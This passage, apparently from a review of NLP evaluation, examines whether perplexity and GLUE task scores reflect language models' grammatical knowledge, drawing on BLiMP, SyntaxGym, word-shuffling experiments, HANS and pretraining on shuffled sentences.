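Qian, Naseem and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, removed the problem with vocabularies by using the same word pieces for all their models. They trained the models, which all had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, on the two larger newswire sets. Some models learned from plain text, while others learned to predict each sentence and its parse tree as a single sequence, with markers among the words to open and close phrases.

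After training on the larger set, the plain models had an average SG score of 66.5 percent, and the models with trees averaged 72.3. A variant that restricts part of the network's attention to particular parts of the tree reached 74.8. On a tenth of BLiMP's pairs, the three averages were 70.8, 75.1 and 75.3. All the models trained on the same text had very similar perplexities. These perplexities are not strictly comparable, because Qian and colleagues used the correct tree of each test sentence to compute them for the models with trees, while the plain models had no tree. But this difference in method is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points in SG score.

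Their results also suggest that one model's SG score is weak evidence about its design in general. OpenAI's small GPT-2 scored 80.8, about 14 points above the plain models trained on newswire. In 2020, Hu and colleagues found almost no gap between OpenAI's model and a GPT-2 they had trained on the same newswire text. Both teams used the same architecture, word pieces and suites, so training settings apparently matter a good deal.

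Yoshida and Oseki (2022), in *Composition, Attention, or Both?*, also controlled for size by training seven kinds of model, each with about 16.6 million parameters, on the 42-million-token set. Five of the seven learned from parse trees. Two of those five, the RNNG and a new design called a composition attention grammar (CAG), merge each finished phrase into a single unit, as if it were one word. The other three treat the tree as a flat sequence. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Licensing" covers reflexive pronouns like "herself" and words like "ever".

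| Model | All suites | Licensing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, text only | 48.1 | 3.7 | 21.1 |
| LSTM, text only | 56.6 | 26.9 | 43.9 |
| LSTM with flat trees | 72.5 | 60.0 | 81.9 |
| Transformer with flat trees | 75.4 | 61.1 | 81.3 |
| The same, with restricted attention | 69.6 | 42.7 | 80.7 |
| RNNG | 81.1 | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| CAG | 83.8 | 87.0 | 79.5 |

Learning from trees generally improved both perplexity and accuracy on grammar tests, but the two measures ranked the models with trees differently. The two Transformers with flat trees had better perplexity than the RNNG and the CAG but lower overall accuracy.

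The breakdown helps explain why. The flat-tree Transformer, which has better perplexity, is about two points ahead of the CAG on agreement but 26 points behind on licensing. Licensing makes up ten of the 34 suites, so it accounts for seven or eight of the 8.4 points between their overall scores. The CAG's higher overall score therefore mostly reflects better handling of reflexives and words like "ever".

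### Tests without parse trees

Ordinary language models rarely learn from parse trees. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) compared designs that learned from text alone. They trained 160 LSTMs and Transformers on English Wikipedia, all with about 68 million parameters and the same 50,000-word vocabulary. They used the complete training text and 15 filtered versions, each without the sentences that contained a particular construction, then tested whether models trained on a filtered version could still handle the missing construction.

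The Transformers had an average perplexity of 47.13 and the LSTMs 53.56. On BLiMP as a whole, the Transformers averaged 71.9 percent and the LSTMs 70.4, a small but statistically significant lead. On the constructions missing from the training text, the Transformers averaged 68.8 percent and the LSTMs 66.7, a difference that was not significant. The researchers conclude that perplexity does not predict how well a model generalizes to constructions it has not seen.

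The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The 2.1-point difference, which was not significant, is larger than the 1.5-point difference, which was. The larger difference was measured on far fewer test sets, so chance could have affected it more. The model with the lower perplexity scored higher in both comparisons, but only by a point or two, even though its perplexity was 12 percent lower.

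The results for single constructions are better evidence against using perplexity to measure grammatical knowledge. When Patil and colleagues removed sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", from the training data, the LSTMs lost 23.2 points on the matching BLiMP pairs and the Transformers lost 7.9. When they removed sentences with "ever" after "only", the LSTMs lost 6.9 points and the Transformers lost 29.3. The models' perplexities, 47.13 and 53.56, give no indication of which design would lose more points in each case.

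They also measured perplexity on the BLiMP sentences themselves. Among the models trained on the complete text, the Transformers had lower perplexity than the LSTMs on Wikipedia (46.58 against 53.07) but slightly higher perplexity on BLiMP's grammatical sentences (50.38 against 49.14). The Transformers' advantage in prediction therefore did not extend to the short, artificial sentences of the grammar test. On the ungrammatical sentences, perplexity was 53.38 for the Transformers and 51.56 for the LSTMs. Replacing every grammatical sentence with its ungrammatical partner raised perplexity by only 5 or 6 percent, about half the difference between the two designs on Wikipedia.

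Perplexity can also miss differences between models of the same design. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner, 2021) tested 12 versions of RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT. Other researchers had trained three on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words. Across the four amounts, lower perplexity tended to go with a higher SG score. Among models trained on the same amount, the two had no clear relation. Two of the models trained on 100 million words had SG scores 15 points apart, and the better one scored higher than all three models trained on a billion.

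The lack of a relation within each group is partly due to how the models were chosen. The trainers had run each setup 10 or 25 times and released only the three models with the lowest perplexity, which left little variation to explain. But a developer choosing among the best few runs is in the same situation. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also used a probe, a small model trained to extract grammatical structure from another model's internal representations. The probe recovered 70.8 and 77.2 percent of the links between words in a sentence's parse for two of the billion-word models, whose perplexities differed by only 0.09.

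### Learning curves for single phenomena

All these comparisons use an average grammar score as well as an average perplexity. Separate scores for each grammatical phenomenon are a better test of the claim that perplexity does not show which phenomena a model has mastered. In the BLiMP paper, Warstadt and colleagues tracked these separate scores by training an LSTM and Transformer-XL on Wikipedia samples of different sizes. The average perplexity was 595 with 125,000 tokens, 212 with 1 million, 92.8 with 8 million and 53 with 64 million.

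They then fitted a straight line to each phenomenon's accuracy to estimate how much it rose each time the training text doubled. The last column of the table shows the LSTM's rate multiplied by nine, the number of doublings between 125,000 and 64 million tokens.

| Phenomenon | LSTM, points per doubling | Transformer-XL, points per doubling | LSTM, rise over nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of reflexives ("girls … themselves") | 6.23 | 5.45 | 56 |
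| Agreement of "this" or "these" with a noun | 4.26 | 4.05 | 38 |
| "Ever" and similar words | 0.78 | 0.55 | 7 |
| Islands | 0.36 | 0.39 | 3 |

As the LSTM's perplexity fell steadily to an eleventh of its starting value, the model came much closer to mastering reflexives but learned almost nothing about islands, a difference that perplexity alone would not reveal. The LSTM in the main experiment, trained on 83 million tokens, still scored only 46.6 percent on islands, which is below chance.

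Warstadt and colleagues calculated that at these rates, both designs would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest phenomena. That figure is not a reliable forecast. They suspect that the true curve is S-shaped and only looks straight at this scale, and GPT-2, trained on an estimated 8 billion tokens, had already reached 70.6 percent on islands.

Four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.56 billion parameters, had nearly the same BLiMP score, and their scores on each of the 12 phenomena were also close. The larger versions predict text better, but they showed no measurable gain in grammar.

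A model can also learn a construction without much change in its average grammar score. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* describes replacing 1 percent of a small GPT-2's training text with generated documents that contained about 3,000 examples of one construction. For one model, the examples illustrated the rule that "only" has to be high enough in the sentence's structure to permit "ever". Speakers accept "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever complain" but not "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever complain". Accuracy on the matching BLiMP set rose from 20.9 to 69.4 percent. It was 17.0 percent when the same amount of generated text did not target the construction.

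Some of the rise may be due to chance. Eight models that the researchers trained on examples of other constructions scored anywhere from 26.1 to 45.4 percent on the same set, though 69.4 percent is well above that range. The overall BLiMP score rose from 74.77 to 76.11, and two of the 67 sets, both about "only" and "ever", account for the whole increase.

The paper reports neither perplexity nor loss, so it does not show that grammar improved while perplexity did not. Better predictions of "ever" after "only" would probably change perplexity very little, because the pattern is so rare in Wikipedia that going from guessing to near mastery would lower a perplexity of 20 by only about 0.0005. The generated documents might also have changed perplexity in other ways, so finding the overall change would require measuring it on the trained models.

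The same paper compares models that differ far more in scale. Its small GPT-2 scored 74.8 percent on BLiMP, while Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained on more than 100,000 times as much text, scored 84.2 percent. But on a set about sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", the larger model scored 49.6 percent, no better than guessing. The small GPT-2 scored 78.9 percent on that set once its training text included examples. Llama 3 8B scored 55 percent on it, higher than the 70B model, although its overall score was slightly lower.

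### Evidence that the two measures agree

The best evidence in perplexity's favour comes from tracking a model through training. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists perplexity and BLiMP accuracy for versions of Pythia saved during training. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The BLiMP figures have a margin of error of about two points.

| Model and training step | Perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
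|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, step 2 | 62,500 | 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M, step 128 | 3,592 | 50.8% |
| Pythia-160M, step 1,000 | 228.5 | 64.7% |
| Pythia-160M, step 2,000 | 110.7 | 71.6% |
| Pythia-70M, step 4,000 | 113.1 | 72.0% |
| Pythia-70M, step 8,000 | 99.0 | 73.9% |

Two models of different sizes had almost the same BLiMP accuracy when they had almost the same perplexity, as one would hope if perplexity were a good proxy. But the table also shows that this relation did not hold early in training, when perplexity fell by a factor of 17 while accuracy stayed around chance. A model can greatly lower its perplexity just by learning which words are common, which doesn't help it choose between two nearly identical sentences.

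The relation weakens again late in training. *CxMP* (2026) finds that two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, reach roughly 80 percent on BLiMP after about 50 billion tokens and then gain only one or two points. Models usually keep improving at prediction long after that stage, so most of the later improvement in perplexity must come from something BLiMP does not measure.

Comparisons between finished models show a similar pattern, with size used as a proxy for perplexity. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests models on words like "ever" in 33 languages. Larger models did better within each family. Google's Gemma 3 rose from 87.9 percent with 1 billion parameters to 97.9 with 27 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 85.4 with 8 billion to 90.9 with 32 billion. But size predicted scores poorly across families. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 93.5, more than the largest Qwen3 tested, though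 the averages may cover slightly different sets of languages. Similarly, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that bigger models are not generally better on BLiMP. RoBERTa beat the much larger Llama 2, and the best small models from the competition beat Llama 2 by a wide margin on islands.

More training text usually improves both perplexity and scores on grammar tests. In *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart of BLiMP, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training text, even when the number of training updates was held constant.

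*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers on what Transformers know about syntax, provides a stronger argument for a single number. The review used the papers that give BLiMP results by phenomenon to rank the models on each phenomenon, then compared the rankings. Models that did well on one phenomenon tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.58. Leaving ties aside, this means that for two models and two phenomena picked at random, the model that did better on one phenomenon also did better on the other about 79 percent of the time. The correlation was highest, at 0.82, between argument structure and control/raising, which both depend on which verbs and adjectives fit which constructions. Quantifiers were the exception, with weak to moderate correlations.

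The review suggests that a single figure could rank models' grammatical ability fairly well, which would be impossible if their abilities in different parts of grammar were unrelated. Graichen and colleagues did not compare the rankings with perplexity, so the review doesn't show that perplexity is that figure. They also found that models that read in both directions scored about nine points higher than left-to-right models, after allowing for the amount of training text. Perplexity can't measure that difference, because masked models, which read in both directions, have no ordinary perplexity.

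A model's ranking can also be consistent when its knowledge is very uneven. The median score in the review was above 85 percent for every kind of agreement and below 75 percent for islands, quantifiers and words like "ever". A model could rank second on every phenomenon and still score close to chance on some of them. So the review weakens the case against using one number to choose between models, but it does not refute the BLiMP paper's original criticism that one number does not show which phenomena a model has learned.

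### When perplexity is a fair proxy

Perplexity is a reasonable substitute for an overall grammar score if the models share a design and a tokenizer, were trained on similar text, and differ a lot in perplexity. The Pythia figures give a rough idea of how large the difference must be. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the larger model's perplexity halved and its BLiMP accuracy rose by seven points. When the smaller model's perplexity fell by an eighth, from 113.1 to 99.0, its accuracy rose by two points, which is within the margin of error. In the Wikipedia experiment with LSTMs and Transformers, a perplexity difference of about an eighth also went with a difference of only one or two points. Perplexity differences of a few percent are too small to support any conclusion about grammar.

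Even a large difference in perplexity is informative only after a model rises above chance on grammar tests and before its score levels off. Most current large models' scores have already levelled off, so for them a lower perplexity is poor evidence of better grammar, at least of the kind BLiMP tests.

Perplexity is a poor proxy for scores on grammar tests when the models differ in architecture, in vocabulary, or in whether they learned from parse trees. Even for similar models, it is a poor proxy for performance on any single grammatical phenomenon. Testing grammar directly takes much less compute than training. BLiMP has 134,000 short sentences, and a model only has to assign each one a probability.

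## Checking whether a GLUE task needs grammar

Every construction in a test text affects a model's perplexity at least slightly, but a construction affects a GLUE score only if getting it wrong changes some of the model's answers. Many grammatical mistakes don't change any. For example, "The cats annoys Tim" has the wrong verb form, but its meaning is clear. A model that hasn't learned agreement could therefore still detect paraphrases or classify film reviews well. The same is true of a model that hasn't learned island constraints or where words like "ever" can appear, so CoLA is the only GLUE task that tests all three.

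The other eight tasks concern meaning. They could show whether a model uses sentence structure to work out who did what to whom, or what a negation applies to.

| Task | Grammar that could change the answer |
|---|---|
| CoLA | any construction that its sentences illustrate |
| SST-2 | what a negation applies to ("never dull") |
| MRPC, QQP, STS-B | who does what to whom ("Can cats catch colds from dogs?" and "Can dogs catch colds from cats?") |
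| MNLI, RTE | who does what to whom, negation, relative clauses, "if" clauses, words like "all" and "some" |
| QNLI | what the question word stands for ("Who hired Ann?" and "Who did Ann hire?") |
| WNLI | which noun a pronoun refers to, though this depends mostly on everyday knowledge |

How much a GLUE task tests grammatical knowledge depends on how many of its examples a model could get right without it.

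### When the words alone are enough

A model that associates "superb" and "delight" with praise can classify the invented film review "The cast is superb and the ending is a delight" as positive, and could still do so if the words were in alphabetical order. "Nobody will call the ending a delight" is harder to classify because the model has to connect "nobody" with the praise.

A model can also solve some inference examples without using grammar. Suppose the premise is "A chef is slicing onions in a busy kitchen" and the hypothesis is "Someone is cutting vegetables". Slicing is a kind of cutting and onions are vegetables, so a model that matches words by meaning will correctly answer that the premise entails the hypothesis. Word matching fails on "The chef thanked the waiter" and "The waiter thanked the chef", because the words are identical but the second sentence doesn't follow from the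 first.

One of the baseline models that Wang and colleagues ran on GLUE in 2018 had no access to word order. It represented each word as a list of numbers and averaged the lists for a sentence, which gives the same result in any order. It still classified 80.0 percent of SST-2's reviews correctly, compared with 85.9 percent for an LSTM. The two models scored 79.1 and 81.7 percent on QQP, and 72.1 and 75.7 percent on QNLI. The gap was much wider on MNLI, which has three possible answers, where they scored 56.0 and 70.3 percent. On CoLA, where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, the order-blind model scored 0.0 and the LSTM only 15.7.

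Across all nine tasks, the order-blind model averaged 58.9 and the LSTM 63.9. CoLA and MNLI account for about two thirds of that difference. Word order may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers trained the entire LSTM on each task, but for the order-blind model they trained only a classifier on top of the averaged word vectors.

### Shuffling the input

A stronger model might use word order even where a weaker one manages without it. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Out of Order* with BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They fine-tuned each model on seven GLUE tasks, leaving out MNLI and WNLI. For the six tasks with two possible answers, they took development examples that a model had answered correctly, kept equal numbers with each answer, and shuffled the words of one sentence. If an example had a second text, they left it intact. They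 shuffled each sentence ten times and averaged the results over the three models.

Accuracy on these examples was 100 percent before shuffling, because the researchers had kept only correct answers. A model that guessed afterwards would score 50. If p is the accuracy after shuffling, the word-order sensitivity score is

s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

A score of 0 means every answer stayed correct, and a score of 1 means accuracy fell to chance. The researchers also swapped two random nouns, which usually leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning.

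| Task | Still correct after shuffling | Word-order sensitivity | Still correct after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7% | 0.99 | 71.8% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 0.49 | 85.9% |
| QQP | 83.2% | 0.34 | 86.9% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 0.32 | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 0.32 | 97.8% |
| QNLI | 89.4% | 0.21 | 94.3% |

When the words were shuffled, the models kept roughly 75 to 90 percent of their correct answers on every two-answer task except CoLA. In one QQP example, a RoBERTa model correctly matched "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" with another question about marijuana and cancer. It gave the same answer when the first question read "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" The seventh task, STS-B, uses similarity scores instead of two answers, and the correlation between the models' scores and the human ones fell only from 89.7 to 87.8.

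The researchers also looked for the cues the models used instead. For SST-2, they took reviews that a RoBERTa model had classified correctly in all five shuffles and estimated which word contributed most to each answer. About 57 percent of those words appeared in a sentiment dictionary. Among the reviews with a listed word, all of those whose word was positive were positive reviews, and 94.4 percent of those whose word was negative were negative reviews.

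On QNLI, the model relied heavily on matching words. It has 144 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Pham and colleagues identified 15 that paired similar words in the question and the answer, such as "manage" and "managed". Disabling those 15 cut accuracy from 100 to 75.5 percent, while disabling 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0 percent.

### What the surviving answers show

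If a model gets an example right with the words in random order, that example can be answered without the original order. The model may still be able to use word order when an example requires it.

Some of the answers that stay correct after shuffling are also lucky guesses. Suppose a model doesn't need word order for a share k of the examples and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy after shuffling is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 1 − s. By that estimate, the models don't need the original order for 51 percent of the RTE examples rather than 76 percent, and for 79 percent of the QNLI examples rather than 89 percent. Pham and colleagues multiply the models' average accuracy of 86.35 percent by the lowest survival rate, 75 percent, and calculate that at least 65 percent of the correct labels in the five tasks are predictable after shuffling. Replacing 75 percent with 51 percent lowers that result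 to 44 percent.

CoLA's score of 0.99 is also easy to misread. After shuffling, the models classified nearly every sentence as unacceptable. This is correct for jumbled words, but it counts as an error whenever the original sentence was acceptable, so accuracy fell to about half. The result shows that models fine-tuned on CoLA respond to word order, but it is weak evidence that they know any particular construction, because rejecting "hat wear Tonya should whose" requires far less grammatical knowledge than rejecting "Whose should Tonya wear hat?"

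A model might also work out the original order from the shuffled words. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) trained a model to restore shuffled sentences. It restored 94.8 percent of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", in which only Sam can do the throwing, but 50.6 percent of sentences like "Sam beats John", in which either order makes sense. They then checked whether RoBERTa's answers on seven tasks, four of them from GLUE, were more likely to stay the same after shuffling when the order was easy to recover. Overall, the answers were more likely to stay the same, although the interval around the estimated effect (−0.09 to 3.67) just includes zero.

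The differences between tasks are more informative. On SST-2 and MRPC, RoBERTa's answers stayed much the same however hard the order was to recover, so these tasks seem to need very little word order. On RTE, its answers became almost random when the order was hard to recover. Some of the RTE answers that survived in the earlier experiment may therefore have depended on structure that the model could reconstruct, perhaps with the help of agreement. Shuffling the words removes their order but leaves their endings, so it can't rule out that a model uses grammar. (Other researchers shuffled the pretraining text itself, and *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) replied that the resulting models still retain information about word order.)

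Pham and colleagues' last experiment is better evidence about what GLUE scores measure. They first trained RoBERTa to distinguish real sentences from ones with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on each task. This made the model 1.5 to 2 times as sensitive to word order as before. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 point on RTE and by less than 0.2 on QQP, MRPC and QNLI, and it fell by 0.3 on SST-2. These gains are so small that the scores would hardly help anyone tell which of the two models was more sensitive to word order, though the researchers present them as a reason to increase that sensitivity.

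### The HANS challenge set

The shuffling experiment left out MNLI, GLUE's largest task and, apart from CoLA, the one where the order-blind baseline fell furthest behind. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used grammatical sentences instead of shuffled ones to test models fine-tuned on MNLI. They suspected the models had learned three shortcuts, so they built a set of examples called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) on which each shortcut gives the right answer half the time.

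The table describes the shortcuts and gives BERT's accuracy on both halves. In each example, the premise does not entail the hypothesis, but a model using the shortcut would predict that it does.

| Shortcut | A premise entails any hypothesis that … | Example where it fails | BERT where it works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
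| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of the premise's words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | is a complete clause within the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it answered "entailment" almost every time, whether or not that was right. Its errors were therefore consistent, although its average of about 55 percent across the six figures in the table looks like guessing. It scored 0 percent on pairs that only swapped the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

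The sentences were not too hard for people. Three annotators with a background in linguistics averaged 97 percent. Crowdworkers averaged 76 percent and did about equally well on both halves, so they evidently weren't using the shortcuts.

The shortcuts work well on MNLI itself. In its training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 do little to discourage the shortcut, because a model could get 133 of them right with another one, answering "contradiction" whenever the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not.

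Earlier tests had found that the same pretrained BERT was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute much of its failure on HANS to MNLI's training examples, which did little to train the model to use that distinction. They fine-tuned BERT again with 30,000 additional examples built like those in HANS, about 8 percent of the size of MNLI's training set. Its accuracy rose to a rounded 100 percent in all six parts of HANS, but only from 84.1 to 84.4 percent on MNLI. The two versions of BERT have almost identical MNLI scores even though they handle subjects and objects very differently.

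Part of that improvement came from learning the templates. The researchers also tried sentence pairs from another dataset. Each pair compares two things, such as cats and dogs, using the same words in a different order. When the correct answer was "no entailment", the extra training raised accuracy from 28 to 73 percent on short pairs, but only from 26 to 33 percent on long ones.

### What CoLA and the diagnostic set offer

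GLUE has two components designed to test linguistic knowledge, CoLA and a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples. The diagnostic set covers much of what the main tasks test only by chance.

Wang and colleagues built it by finding sentences in news, Wikipedia, Reddit and academic papers that could easily illustrate a phenomenon. They made small edits to turn each one into a pair, then labelled the pair in both directions, with each sentence in turn as the premise. They tagged the examples for 33 phenomena in four categories, and an example can belong to more than one:

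- Lexical semantics (368 examples) covers word meaning, including negative prefixes like "un-".
- Predicate-argument structure (424) is the category closest to grammar. It covers passives, relative clauses, pronouns and the roles of subjects and objects. "Jake broke the vase" entails "The vase broke" but not "Jake broke".
- Logic (364) covers negation, "if", "or", and words like "all" and "some".
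- Knowledge (284) covers common sense and facts about the world.

Shortcuts based on shared words do badly on many of these pairs. "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", even though the second sentence is just the first with its last two words deleted. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their baselines treated deleted words as a sign of entailment, much like the models that later failed on HANS.

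GLUE's creators point out that they chose the diagnostic set's examples by hand, so a score on it doesn't predict performance in ordinary use. They advise comparing different models on the same category rather than one model's scores across categories, since some categories may have harder examples. The set is also small. Its 33 phenomena have only a few dozen examples each on average, and on 40 independent examples a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent could easily score anywhere from 35 to 65 percent.

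GLUE's diagnostic set doesn't test whether sentences are well formed, and the answers it scores come from a classifier fine-tuned on MNLI. A poor result on passives may reflect a shortcut learned from MNLI's training data, as poor results on HANS did, even if the pretrained model handles passives well.

### When models overtook the human score

In *Human vs. Muppet* (May 2019), Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance on GLUE at 87.1, when the best system scored 83.9. They hired crowdworkers, who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and took the majority answer of five people on up to 500 test items per task. They call the estimate conservative. On CoLA, for example, the crowdworkers scored 66.4 and the best system scored 65.4, while the linguistics students who had checked CoLA's labels scored 71.3.

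WNLI accounted for all of the human lead over the best system. Crowdworkers scored 95.9 on it and the system scored 65.1, which is what a model gets by always giving the more common answer. Averaged over GLUE's nine tasks, that difference adds 3.4 points to the human lead, slightly more than the overall gap of 3.2. On average, the system was level with the crowdworkers on the other eight tasks.

Models passed the human estimate within weeks. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported on 18 June that a Microsoft system had reached 87.6 after a large improvement on WNLI. Pham and colleagues instead say that RoBERTa was the first model to pass the human estimate, in July. By early July the best score was 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE*, and researchers had raised accuracy on WNLI to 90.4 percent by generating extra training examples. A rise from 65.1 to 90.4 on that task adds 2.8 points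 to the GLUE average, over half of the improvement since May. Better grammar probably contributed little to that rise, since WNLI mainly tests everyday knowledge. On the diagnostic set, the best models still scored 42, compared with 80 for people.

SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set for that reason, but it dropped CoLA, so none of its eight scored tasks tests acceptability. A model soon passed its human score of 89.8 too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3.

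Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are close to the highest score anyone has reached and the differences between them are within the margin of error. By this definition, models can pass a benchmark's human estimate before it is saturated. The paper found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it examined. Margins of error matter for GLUE's average because WNLI's 146 test examples have the same weight as MNLI's 20,000. If a model has 90 percent accuracy on WNLI, chance alone can shift its WNLI score by five points either way and its GLUE average by half a point.

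GLUE no longer separates the strongest models, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites it as a warning about models that learn the quirks of a fixed test. Researchers still use it to compare small models and training methods. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025), for instance, fine-tunes the smallest GPT-2 on all nine tasks to compare training strategies. Others have copied the format for Korean, Russian, Bulgarian and Sinhala, and *ltzGLUE* (2026) does the same for Luxembourgish. In any of these settings, a model may get better at the tasks without learning more grammar.

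### Three checks on a task score

Anyone with access to a model and its test examples can check how far a task score depends on grammar.

1. **Shuffle the input.** Take examples that the model answers correctly, with equal numbers of each answer, and shuffle the words several times. Convert the accuracy into a sensitivity score so that lucky guesses don't count. If sensitivity is low, most of the task score is compatible with ignoring word order. If it is high, look at which answers changed, because a model may simply be reacting to strange input. Training an order-blind model on the same task avoids this problem, since its score shows directly how far the words alone can go.

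2. **Remove part of the input.** For an inference task, delete every premise and train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It should do no better than always giving the most common answer. On standard inference datasets, earlier researchers whom McCoy and colleagues cite did far better than chance this way, which means that the wording of the hypotheses gives away some of the answers. Wang and colleagues ran this check on their diagnostic set with two classifiers, which scored 32.7 and 36.4 percent on three possible answers, close to chance. For sentiment, one can keep only the most positive or negative word in each review.

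3. **Test on a challenge set.** Choose a construction and write pairs in which a shortcut and the correct reading give different answers, along with similar pairs in which they agree. Report the two groups separately, and have people answer the same items to make sure that the sentences are clear. If the model fails, test the pretrained version on the same construction before concluding that it lacks the grammar, because fine-tuning may have taught it a shortcut.

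## Separating what pretraining taught from what fine-tuning taught

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a paraphrase task after fine-tuning, and the task includes pairs like "Can cats catch colds from dogs?" and "Can dogs catch colds from cats?" The score has three possible explanations. The model may have learned in pretraining how English word order distinguishes subjects from objects, or it may have learned this from the task's own training examples. It may also never have learned the distinction, because so few of the examples require it.

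Shuffling the test sentences helps show whether a task needs word order, but not when the model learned to use it. For that, researchers need models with different training histories. They can test a pretrained model before fine-tuning it, or pretrain another model on text that lacks the grammar in question and then fine-tune it as usual. They can also leave that grammar out of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows the results we would expect under each explanation.

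| If the grammar … | Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | Grammar missing from pretraining only | Grammar missing from both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| came from pretraining | passes a grammar test | low task score | low task score |
| came from fine-tuning | fails a grammar test | high task score | low task score |
| is irrelevant to the task | may pass or fail | high task score | high task score |

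A fine-tuned model's score often has more than one partial explanation. For example, the task may need grammar for only a tenth of its examples, and pretraining may already have taught the model something it would have learned from fine-tuning anyway.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on books and English Wikipedia after shuffling the words of every sentence so that none stayed in its original place. This removed the original word order, but the model could still learn which words tend to occur in the same sentence. The researchers then fine-tuned it on normal sentences from seven GLUE tasks and from PAWS, a paraphrase dataset whose pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

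They compared it with a RoBERTa pretrained on the normal text and with three baselines:

- a model pretrained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so that it couldn't learn which words belong together
- a model pretrained on normal text but without position embeddings, the part of the input that marks where each word stands, so that it treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words
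- a randomly initialized model, which had no pretraining at all

The table gives accuracy in percent. The MNLI figures are for test examples from the same sources as its training examples.

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words | No positions | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 91.3 | about 91 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 81.5 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 66.9 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
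| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 70.6 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 53.7 | 54.8 | 53.0 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 56.6 |

The model pretrained on shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points below the normal one on average. The model without pretraining scored about 21 points below it, so shuffled sentences provided roughly 18 of the 21 points that pretraining adds. Most of that benefit must come from learning which words occur together, because the model pretrained on random words was 18 points behind the normal one. A model pretrained on sentences shuffled in chunks of up to four words was only 1.3 points behind.

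The last column is also a useful baseline for any fine-tuned score. On SST-2, a model with no pretraining gets 82 percent and the normal model gets 93.8, so pretraining accounts for only about 12 points. If we compared the normal model with random guessing, which gets about 50 percent, we would credit pretraining with about 44 points.

CoLA is missing from the table because its scores varied so much from run to run. The normal model averaged 52.5 with a standard deviation of 21, and the shuffled-sentence model averaged 31.1 with a standard deviation of 10, so the gap between them is about as large as the normal model's standard deviation. Shuffling in two-word chunks gave 50.8 and shuffling in four-word chunks gave 35.3, even though the longer chunks preserve more word order. The one GLUE task that directly tests acceptability was the least reliable in this experiment, and a CoLA score from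 a single run is weak evidence about any model.

### Taking word order out of fine-tuning too

A small gap could mean that the tasks don't need word order, or that the model pretrained on shuffled sentences learned to use word order during fine-tuning. To find out, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in the fine-tuning examples too, then tested the models on normal sentences.

On QQP and QNLI, accuracy fell only slightly, so these tasks seem to need very little information about word order in either pretraining or fine-tuning. On MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC, accuracy dropped noticeably but could still exceed 80 percent. Normal word order in fine-tuning mattered most for CoLA, RTE and PAWS. Models pretrained on shuffled sentences also did worse after shuffled fine-tuning, so they had been learning about word order from the normal fine-tuning examples.

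PAWS shows how fine-tuning can supply what pretraining left out. The shuffled-sentence model reached 89.7 percent on it, while most of the models without useful pretraining scored within a few points of 57 percent. A high PAWS score therefore shows that a model can use word order by the end of fine-tuning, but not that it could before.

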